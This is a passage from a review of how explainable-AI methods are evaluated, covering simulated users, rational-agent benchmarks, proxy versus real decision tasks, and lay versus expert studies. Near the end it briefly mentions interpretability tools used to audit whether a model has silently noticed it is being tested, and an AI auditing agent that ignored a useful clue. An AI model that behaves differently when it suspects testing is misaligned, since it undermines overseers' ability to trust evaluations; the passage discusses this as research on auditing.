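|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2 | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
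| | Anchor | 89.2 | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3 | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 92.9 | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 56.3 | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 56.0 | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | None | 52.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Data error | SHAP | 63.2 | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 64.8 | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 55.2 | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | None (outputs only) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

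The large differences between methods appeared with both the simulated user and people. LIME was far ahead in the counterfactual task, while SHAP and GAM were far ahead in finding the data error. LIME fits a straight line to the model around the case in question, so the sign of a feature's weight nearly gives the answer to the counterfactual task. A positive SHAP weight does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. A researcher who had screened methods with the counterfactual task would have rejected SHAP and GAM, the two that work best for finding the data error.

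Chen and colleagues also used the simulated users to help design the data-error study. The simulated users did poorly with ten or fewer cases per question, so the human participants saw 1,000 cases, summarised in scatter plots.

The evidence from forward simulation is weaker. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted new cases without explanations, but the simulated user saw an explanation of every case it predicted. Its score of 100 percent with LIME may therefore only mean that the explanation revealed the output. The simulated user and the participants produced the same ranking, but on different tasks. The comparison also covers only two of the five explanation methods that Hase and Bansal tested, and the margins of error for the participants overlap.

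Small differences between simulated users did not carry over to people. In the counterfactual task with the most training, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse with SHAP. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between simulated users, and not to use a simulated user's accuracy to predict people's accuracy.

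People shown SHAP explanations in the counterfactual task also scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They may have misread the weights, as people misread the highlighted concepts in the Two4Two study. A program trained on the right answers will usually learn to ignore or even reverse a misleading cue, so it gives little warning that an explanation will mislead people. It may also find a pattern in the fourth decimal place that no person would notice. By design, SimEvals leaves out such human factors and how explanations are displayed.

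Simulated users' results can also differ from people's. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Pruthi and colleagues in which a program learned to imitate a model with the help of explanations, but its results differed considerably from those of people. Pruthi and colleagues had not tried to give the program the same information and procedure as their human participants.

### Explanations built to have one property

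If LIME wins a comparison, the researcher still doesn't know why, or whether it would win on another task. Nofshin and colleagues therefore compared properties of explanations in a procedure they call XAIsim2real. All their explanations were feature attributions, with weights w for an input x. They measured three properties:

- Faithfulness is how well the weights reproduce the model's output. The researcher takes inputs x′ near x, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The loss is the average of (f(x′) − x′ᵀw)², or, for a model that answers yes or no, the share of inputs for which the two disagree.
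- Sparsity is measured by the number of weights that are not zero. Fewer is sparser.
- Robustness means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The loss is the largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a fixed distance of x, where w′ is the explanation for x′.

Nofshin and colleagues made each explanation as faithful as its other properties allowed, because an explanation with every weight at zero would be perfectly sparse but useless. They produced four kinds of explanation: faithful only, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust.

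They also wrote the models by hand, choosing functions for which the properties conflict. The first used one feature at a time, and which one depended on the input. The second combined a linear trend with rapid waves, so a faithful explanation followed the waves and a robust one followed the trend. The third used ten features whose influence changed abruptly between regions of inputs.

The simulated user was a decision tree of depth two, so it made at most two yes-or-no checks before answering, such as whether a weight was above 0.1 and then whether a measurement was below 0.5. Its inputs were rounded to one significant figure, and it was trained on ten examples. These limits were meant to resemble what a person could pick up in one session. Using nearest neighbours or a small neural network instead gave similar results.

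A second version of the simulated user had a limited cognitive budget. In forward simulation, it estimated the output from only the two largest weights. Three tasks, three models and two simulated users made 18 conditions, ten of which showed clear differences between explanations.

Faithful explanations worked best for the forbidden-feature task, and robust ones worked best for counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, faithful explanations and sparse explanations did equally well with an unlimited budget, but sparse ones did best with a limited budget.

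### Testing the predictions on people

Nofshin and colleagues tested four of the ten conditions with people on Prolific. Participants treated invented aliens, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI. In forward simulation, for example, participants decided whether an alien was healthy. The researchers repeated this task with a timer to imitate the limited budget.

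Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, studied ten examples with the right answers and then answered 30 questions. There were 16 groups, one for each combination of four conditions and four kinds of explanation. The median group size was ten, and the smallest group had seven people.

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held across all participants who passed the checks, and 13 held across the better-performing half of each group. The paper's abstract claims that XAIsim2real "accurately predicts user preferences across three tasks", but the study measured accuracy, not preference, and fewer than half the predictions held across all participants.

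With so few people, many real differences would not have reached significance, so the ten predictions that failed are not necessarily wrong. But the design also favoured the predictions. The researchers chose conditions in which the simulations had shown clear differences. They also chose many test questions because the simulated user had answered them correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with others, though they added other kinds of questions as a safeguard.

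The figure of 13 needs more caution because the researchers selected the better half of each group by its results, which leaves only five people from a group of ten. Suppose half the people with explanation A work out how to use it and get all 30 questions right, while the others guess and get 15. With explanation B, everyone gets 25. B has the higher average, 25 to 22.5, but A comes out ahead if only the better halves are compared, 30 to 25. The selection also reduces the spread of scores within each group, which makes a difference more likely to appear significant.

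Nofshin and colleagues looked at the better-performing half of participants because some participants had clearly found a way to use the explanations while others were close to guessing, and the simulated user resembled the first group. Results from the better half may be informative if an explanation's real users will have time to learn it. But a researcher screening methods also needs to know how many people will perform that well.

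They also report that no explanation did better for the simulated user but worse for people. This would be useful if it held up, because a filter that reverses the order of two explanations is worse than one that misses the difference between them. However, groups of ten would seldom reveal a reversal, and the statistical test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference in only one direction.

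The evidence on time pressure is the weakest. The results table shows no significant difference across all participants in any of the five predicted comparisons. According to the text, sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure (p < 0.01), but it doesn't specify for which participants. This is probably the better half, since the total of 13 is correct only if three of the five time-pressure predictions held for them. The abstract calls the effect of a limited cognitive budget "a trend confirmed with real users", but the confirmation seems to depend on about five selected people per group.

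The prediction about robust explanations was successful, but in counterfactual simulation these explanations did not change from one case to the next. A decision tree can only use information that varies between its examples, so its predictions must have come from the rest of the input. Several participants also ignored the alien researcher's advice and worked out from the examples which measurements raised the risk score. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an unchanging explanation was easier to ignore. The study had no arm without explanations, so it can't show whether the robust explanations helped at all or only distracted people less than the others.

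The simulated user also made mistakes that people avoided. In the forbidden-feature task, people concluded that a feature had been used whenever its weight was not zero. The tree picked a higher cut-off that fitted its ten examples equally well, so it missed cases with small weights. Nofshin and colleagues propose running a small pilot study first and adjusting the simulated user until its results resemble the participants'.

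### An upper bound on what an explanation could add

Another approach is to calculate how well a perfect user would do. Guo and colleagues do this with an idealised decision-maker that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) earlier used this idea to judge how well people make decisions from charts.

If u(a, s) is the score for action a when the true state is s, the best fixed action scores

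R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Choosing the best action for each case from its details x scores

R_X = Eₓ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]].

The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most that information about individual cases can add to the best fixed action.

Suppose that 20 of 100 card payments are fraudulent and each right decision scores one point. Approving every payment scores 80. Suppose also that the payment details single out 20 suspicious payments, of which 15 are fraudulent, and give no further information about the rest. Declining those 20 and approving the others scores 90, so an explanation calculated from these details cannot take an analyst above 90 on average. An analyst who scores 70 without the explanation could still gain 20 points from it, but she would gain 10 if she were just told to approve every payment.

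This bound is the same for every explanation method, so it can rule out a task but cannot rank methods. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues give the decision-maker only the explanation and calculate her score. In their biopsy example, showing a similar earlier case scored higher than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation scored far below the full patient data. They warn that this ranking may not match how useful the methods are to people. A notice that the model is often wrong might make a doctor rely more on her own examination, but it gets no credit under this measure because it is the same for every patient. A SimEval would give it no credit either.

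The researcher can also check what people already know by asking a few to make decisions without explanations. The idealised decision-maker then uses them as her only evidence. If she does almost as well with their decisions as with the full details, an explanation can add little. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, one of the three researchers behind the framework, recommends doing both checks before showing anyone an explanation.

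Guo and colleagues applied these checks to two published studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did poorly without help, and the explanations contained useful information that their decisions lacked. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what they could already tell, and none changed accuracy by more than two points. The checks were consistent with the results of both studies, but Guo and colleagues already knew those results when they did the analysis, so they did not predict them.

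Random heatmaps also raised accuracy for the hotel reviews, by seven points. Highlighting random words adds no information about whether a review is deceptive, so the gain must have had another cause, perhaps that people read more carefully. The gain is consistent with the bound, because these participants' accuracy was far below it, but the calculation could not have predicted it.

The bound is also hard to estimate for images and text. Every X-ray is unique, so a decision-maker who learns from a set of X-rays could memorise each diagnosis and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and treating each group as a single case. People could still exceed the supposed bound if they notice details in the original X-rays that the grouping removed, or if they know something that is not in the data, such as how a patient looks in person. To test for this, the researcher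 adds people's decisions to the data and checks whether the decision-maker's score rises.

A similar calculation can compare ways of showing a model's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes how to assess the value of this information before people see it.

The framework also helps to interpret SimEvals. Its idealised decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation if she already has the input and output, yet explanations clearly helped the simulated users of Chen and colleagues. In forward simulation, one reason is that these users were still learning. Without explanations, their accuracy rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent with more examples, and a perfect learner with enough examples would predict the model's output without explanations. Explanations left the users with less to learn from the examples. The counterfactual task is different because every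 question concerned a new model, and LIME's weights added information about it.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a participant, look at the same explanation and answer in words. The researcher does not have to convert the explanation into numbers or train a separate program for each task.

Nofshin and colleagues advise caution about using language models as simulated users. Anyone can inspect and change the limits of the decision tree they use, such as its depth and the rounding of numbers, but a language model's assumptions about memory and learning are hidden. The model may keep track of a long list of weights that a person would forget, making a complicated explanation look more useful than it is.

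Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people in a small auditing task. They trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and asked Qwen to judge which kind it had been given. The explanations listed one to five features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into simpler parts, had identified as most important. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by two, three and four percentage points with three, four and five features respectively. For an idealised decision-maker, the value of the explanation stopped growing after three features.

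Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen did not use all the available information, and suggest that training might help users extract more. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would need the same training or would also benefit from a fourth and fifth feature.

To test whether a language model can replace participants in a screen, researchers would have to give the model and a group of people the same questions in the same arms, including the placebo arm and the arm without explanations. The two sets of results would also have to rank the explanations in the same order, because a model could match people's average accuracy and still produce a different ranking. The questions have to be new, because a model trained on reports of a published study may reproduce the reported result without using the explanations.

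## Whether proxy results predict real decisions

A lay study on a proxy task differs from an expert study in both the task and the participants, so if the results don't match, researchers can't tell which one caused the mismatch. To isolate the effect of the task, they can recruit the same kind of participant for both tasks. Some participants predict what a model will decide, and others make the decision themselves with the model's help.

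### The food-image experiments

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using 24 pictures of food. The question for each plate was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI, which the researchers set to be 75 percent accurate, also answered the question.

Each participant saw example-based explanations for 12 plates and rule-based ones for the other 12. Example-based explanations showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, while rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The explanations could expose the AI's mistakes. For example, it listed avocados and bacon for a plate that held beets and apples, and it grouped churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries.

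In the proxy task, forward simulation, participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation but not the fat content, then gave their own answer. A third arm had the AI's answers without explanations, and a fourth had no AI.

All participants were adults in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After excluding people who failed simple checks, such as naming the colour of the sky, the researchers analysed 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the decision task. Of the people in the decision task, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only the AI's answers and 18 had no AI.

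| Measure | Predicting, examples | Predicting, rules | Deciding, examples | Deciding, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all plates | 0.64 | 0.64 | about 0.74 | about 0.73 |
| Correct answers, AI in error | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

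The two approximate figures follow from people's accuracy when the AI was right (0.78 with examples and 0.81 with rules) and when it was wrong. Participants who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the AI that gave examples. Those who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the AI that gave rules, but when the AI was wrong, they were right significantly more often with examples. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real decisions, and that people do not necessarily perform better with the system they prefer.

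Explanations helped in the decision task. People who saw them were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw only the AI's answers and 46 percent for those without AI. But anyone who copied every answer from the AI would have been right 75 percent of the time.

### What reversed and what did not

A researcher who screened on overall accuracy would have found no difference between the two explanations in either the proxy task or the decision task. Only trust and preference reversed between the tasks. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey of user studies, likewise lists no significant difference between the two explanations in how well people and the AI performed together.

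The difference on AI errors may matter more than the tie, because catching errors is a main reason to have a person check an AI. The proxy task did not show this difference. But each participant in the proxy task saw only three errors with each type of explanation. If the decision task followed the same schedule, a gap of 15 percentage points amounts to less than half a plate per person. The gap also had little effect on overall accuracy, because people were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate with rules when the AI was right. In a job where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, the examples would still be the better choice.

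A researcher who chose by ratings in the proxy task would have picked the examples, which later helped people catch more errors. Ratings from the people making the real decisions would have favored the rules. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against choosing by ratings than against using proxy tasks. But they do not show that ratings from proxy tasks are reliable, because with only two explanations, a random choice would pick the better one half the time.

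The proxy task was also a poor test of the explanations. Participants knew each plate's true fat content, so they could have matched the AI's answer about 75 percent of the time by always predicting that it would be right. They averaged 64 percent. Many must have lost points by trying to work out when the AI would be wrong. The proxy task had no arm without explanations, so it could not show whether the explanations helped participants predict the AI's errors. Colin and colleagues had balanced their animal pictures to prevent a similar shortcut.

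The two experiments differed in more than the task. Participants earned $2 for about seven minutes of predictions and $5 for about ten minutes of decisions. In the decision task, the explanations also included the AI's verdict on which side of the threshold the plate fell. This verdict may have made the list of ingredients seem more authoritative and so raised trust in the rules. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not remove the other differences.

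### The attention account

Buçinca and colleagues think ratings differed between the tasks because the tasks demanded different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when deciding whether a meal is fatty, they can accept the AI's answer at a glance.

In the proxy task, participants found the rules more demanding than the examples, which the researchers suggest is why they preferred the examples when they had to study both. People making decisions could avoid the effort by accepting the AI's answer, and may have thought an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent. This would explain why they trusted the rules more and caught fewer errors when using them.

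However, the accuracy figures suggest that people did not ignore the rules. With rules, they agreed with the AI on 81 percent of plates when it was right and 52 percent when it was wrong. People without AI scored no better than guessing, so those with rules probably didn't rely on their knowledge of food alone, and many must have read at least some of the ingredients.

The researchers support the attention account with a third study, in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These ratings resemble those from the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made people study the explanations, as the proxy task had.

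Chance probably doesn't explain the result. If 37 percent of people prefer examples, as in the online decision task, at least eight of 11 participants would prefer them only about 2 percent of the time. But graduate students in a laboratory may have different preferences from online workers even without thinking aloud. The laboratory participants also agreed with the AI's errors more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. Thinking aloud may therefore have changed which explanation people liked without helping them use it.

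Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found more direct signs that people skip explanations. They analysed data from 283 people on Prolific who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most arms), and chose again. In one case, the explanation contained an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people tested missed it.

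This figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The researchers say they hid the instruction too well, and they put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to read an explanation more closely when it might change their answer, though the analysis was exploratory. Spillner and colleagues had no prediction task, so they could not check whether one would have made people read more.

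Spending longer on an explanation did not reliably help people judge the AI. Written explanations held people's attention longest, but people with no experience of AI who read them switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 77 percent of cases, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 73 percent. In a small eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were checking and did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice. A proxy task that makes everyone read the explanation could therefore fail to show whether users would ignore it in practice or be distracted by it from the case.

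### Models that are easier to predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had the same people do both tasks. Participants saw details of New York apartments and a model that estimated their prices. For each apartment in the test, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then estimated the price themselves.

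The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or those two and six others. Participants either saw how much each feature contributed to the price or saw none of the model's workings. For ordinary apartments, all four groups saw the same estimates, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its estimates. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made people's own estimates more accurate. But those who saw the two-feature model with its workings followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model without its workings.

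The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment added $1.05 million. Participants who saw the model's workings corrected this mistake less than those who did not. Three further experiments tested whether the result held and what caused it.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of visible workings on correcting the mistake |
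|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's estimate | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a warning about unusual apartments | No clear effect |

The harm remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's estimate. Guessing therefore doesn't fully explain the harm, though it might have influenced people's own estimates, since those who saw the workings would have had an inflated figure in mind. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd mix of rooms. The results with the warning fit this explanation, as do those of the third experiment, where people had to consider each apartment before the model appeared.

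These experiments show more clearly than the food study how forward simulation can mislead. The two tasks used the same people, pay and display, but required different reasoning. A participant can predict the model's price perfectly by multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and adding the value of the floor area, without considering whether anyone would pay that much for a third bathroom. She also has to consider that to price the apartment well.

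The prediction task still had some use as a screen. In the first two experiments, people found the eight-feature model with visible workings the hardest to predict and also made the largest errors in their own estimates with it, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Screening on prediction would have correctly rejected this worst presentation, but it would have passed a simple model with visible workings that did not improve decisions.

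### Evidence from newer studies

As of October 2026, no independent replication of the food-image experiments has turned up. No study from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that gives comparable people the same explanations in both a prediction task and a decision task. Newer studies mostly test decisions alone, so they can show what results a proxy task would have to predict, but not whether it would predict them.

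The effects of explanations on decisions vary widely. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance on the AI by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

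*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much larger benefit on questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw explanations from a language model scored 72.5 percent. The AI alone scored 60 percent, so people with explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers, but they corrected fewer than half of its errors.

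Results therefore differ between decision tasks, as well as between decision tasks and proxy tasks. The hotel-review and product-review studies that Guo and colleagues re-analysed differed in the same way. If a proxy result does not hold on a decision task, part of the reason may be that results vary from one decision task to another. To measure how much of the mismatch comes from using a proxy, researchers would have to compare several explanations across several proxy tasks and several decision tasks.

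The newer studies also had mixed results on whether people's ratings matched their performance. On the LSAT questions, they did. But in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, while counterfactual ones improved their performance but satisfied them less. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), seven of the 11 participants who preferred feature-based explanations did better with examples.

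### When reading the explanation is the job

The attention account applies to people who can finish their work without the explanation. An engineer who wants to know why a model fails cannot find out by accepting its outputs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two such tasks. In one, people study the explanations of a model with a known bug and identify the wrong reasons behind its outputs. In the other, they compare explanations of two models that perform about equally well and choose the one without the bug. A proxy task that makes participants study explanations should misrepresent these jobs much less than it misrepresents a decision about food, though the food and apartment experiments did not test this.

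Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew that their model gave a large weight to bathrooms, so they could predict which apartments it would overprice and build their test around them. The same information made participants worse at pricing these apartments. The researchers also point out that some people need to predict a model's output as part of their job, such as field workers who apply simple decision rules.

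Other papers defend forward simulation as a minimum standard, even for explanations meant to support decisions. *CoAX* (2026) treats the ability to predict an AI as a prerequisite for working well with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that helping people predict an AI may not improve their decisions, but argues that explanations that fail to help with prediction under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, researchers can use a proxy task to rule out methods, but not to show that the remaining ones improve decisions.

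But a display can improve decisions without helping anyone predict the model. The warning about unusual apartments improved people's estimates but did not show how the model set its price. It might even have made their predictions of the model worse, since people who could not see the model's workings already tended to assume, wrongly, that it would allow for odd layouts. Although the warning is not an explanation of the model in the usual sense, some explanation methods may also help by pointing out a detail of the case that the user had missed, and screening by forward simulation would reject those methods.

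For decision support, researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving lay participants a decision to make. The food study's decision task also had known answers and used online workers. Basic pay was $565 for 113 recruits, compared with $400 for the 200 who predicted the AI's decisions. Participants could ignore the explanation, as many real users can.

A proxy task for auditing has to use the kind of question that auditors will ask. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic has used interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model has noticed, without saying so, that it is being tested. The paper proposes testing such tools on unusual behaviour whose cause researchers can confirm by changing the prompt. If a tool failed these tests, that would suggest it will also fail on the harder questions with no known answer. Success is informative only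 if the causes that researchers can confirm this way resemble those that auditors look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI agent could get a useful clue from a tool during an audit and never use it. Human auditors may behave differently, but a proxy task would not show whether they do if it gave participants the right output at the right moment. Participants in a proxy for auditing should therefore choose which tools to use and when.

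## From lay participants to working experts

The food-image and apartment experiments tested lay people, so they don't show how the results would change with experts. A method that helps lay people may do little for someone who has done the job for years, or help them in a different way.

### What expertise may change

Experts often have an opinion about a case before they read the explanation. According to Orson Xu, a Columbia University researcher quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians check an explanation against the diagnosis they already have in mind, so they tend to catch a bad one. Lay people may use the explanation to form their opinion, so a confident but wrong explanation can mislead them more easily.

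Experts may also read faster, because they know which details usually matter, and they may use explanations in ways that lay people would not. The three fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed after their study each used the explanations differently. One used them to decide which parts of the payment data to examine. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and said this made the work much faster. The third read them carefully and double-checked them.

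An explanation is less useful to people who would have noticed the same things without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts, which would explain why it did not help them make better decisions. But how much help people need depends on how hard the task is for them, so professionals do not always need less than lay people. A family doctor may find a rare skin disease as hard to identify as a lay person finds an ordinary mole.

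Finally, professionals' errors have more serious consequences than losing part of a bonus, and those consequences can change even within one job. The analysts said that managers regularly tell them what to aim for, and that the required speed may differ during Black Friday sales.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. Most also report too little about participants' knowledge of the field, AI and data analysis for readers to compare results properly. The survey suggests that differences in this knowledge may be one reason studies contradict each other.

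### Separating knowledge from profession

Doctors differ from online workers in age, education and pay as well as in medical knowledge. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowledge by changing the material instead of the people. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 participants a classifier of handwritten digits, using either familiar digits or those of Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they thought the classifier's answers and explanations were. The study used only explanations by example, so it does not show whether knowledge changes which explanation method works best.

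*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes a design with two groups, computer science students and doctors, and three tasks. In the first, participants tell male from female monarch butterflies, and only the students receive a lesson on the difference, so the students are the experts. In the second, both groups learn to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. If the groups still differ, something other than knowledge must be responsible. The third task uses chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which the doctors learned to read in medical school. Researchers could use this design to test whether a method's success depends on knowledge. However, the study measures how far people trust an explanation, not whether they make better decisions with it.

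### Lay people and physicians in dermatology

The largest recent comparison gave lay people and physicians the same four displays. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant saw 12 images of skin and an AI's diagnosis of each, in one of these forms:

- the diagnosis and the AI's confidence, with no explanation
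- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the same with similar images that carried the same diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

The lay participants decided whether each image showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images. Participants were right 69.7 percent of the time without the AI and 75.8 percent of the time with it. The table shows how each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows the average change if the AI had been right about only half the images.

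| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | If the AI were right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was usually right. If it had been wrong half the time, written explanations would have ranked last instead of first. This assumes that people would react to each image in the same way, although they would probably follow an AI less after seeing it fail often. Even so, balancing right and wrong outputs in a lay study can change which method ranks first. Researchers who report results for right and wrong outputs separately can recalculate the average for the real system's error rate.

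The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 percent of cases. The AI's diagnosis without an explanation, which had helped lay people least, raised this by 25.8 points, the largest gain of the four displays. Written explanations, which had helped lay people most, raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest gain.

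There is only weak evidence for this apparent reversal, which would make a lay screen misleading if it were real. The 8.1-point difference between the physicians' best and worst displays could easily be chance (p = 0.268), and direct comparisons of overall accuracy found no significant differences between the displays in either group. The tasks also differed, and Xu and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable.

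They also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. But the physicians were right in about one case in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. When the AI was wrong, most of them would probably have been wrong without its advice too. The lay people started at about 70 percent, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further.

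Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to compare people with different amounts of training. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were "deferential" (p = 0.037), meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people from an AI's mistakes, but a participant who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the difficult cases alone would also count as deferential.

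The physicians' resistance also seems to depend on when they see the AI's diagnosis. Some participants made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the AI's answer from the start. Among physicians with written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. A lay study in which everyone answers alone first may therefore be a poor guide to how a method will work in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

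With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). A hospital that wanted its doctors to know when to ask a specialist might therefore prefer written explanations, even though they raised accuracy least. When the AI was wrong, however, written explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

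### The first fraud study

Differences between a lay study and an expert study can come from the task as well as the participants. The two studies of card fraud reached different conclusions with the same three analysts and the same methods. No lay people took part, so the studies show what can happen when researchers simplify a task for experts, but not how experts differ from lay people.

In the first study, Jesus and colleagues chose payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline each payment, and the main measure was accuracy. With only the payment data, they were right 62.0 percent of the time. Adding the model's score cut this to 51.0 percent, about the same as guessing. Adding an explanation to the score raised accuracy to between 56.5 and 59.7 percent, depending on the explanation method.

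Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the first study had found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. Analysts were significantly faster with explanations than with the payment data alone, but no faster than with the score.

Half is an unrealistic share of fraud. Among the payments that the merchant's analysts normally review, the share is about 15 percent. This share is the base rate, and accuracy depends on it:

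accuracy = b × c + (1 − b) × (1 − d),

where b is the base rate of fraud, c is the share of frauds that the analysts catch, and d is the share of legitimate payments that they wrongly decline. The next table applies this formula to the first study's results, assuming the analysts would catch and decline the same shares at a base rate of 15 percent. All figures are percentages.

| Arm | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Published accuracy, 50% fraud | Calculated accuracy, 15% fraud |
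|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 35.9 | 15.7 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| Score | 25.0 | 19.6 | 51.0 | 72.1 |
| Score and LIME | 27.0 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6 | 12.7 | 56.5 | 78.1 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 31.1 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 79.5 |

The calculated figures are approximate. For payment data alone at 50 percent fraud, the formula gives 60.1 percent, while the published figure is 62.0. Payment data alone had the highest accuracy in the study, but by this formula all three explanation methods would have scored higher at the real base rate. LIME would also have overtaken TreeSHAP, because accuracy then depends mostly on not declining honest customers. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but a researcher who chose the method with the highest accuracy would have chosen differently at the real base rate.

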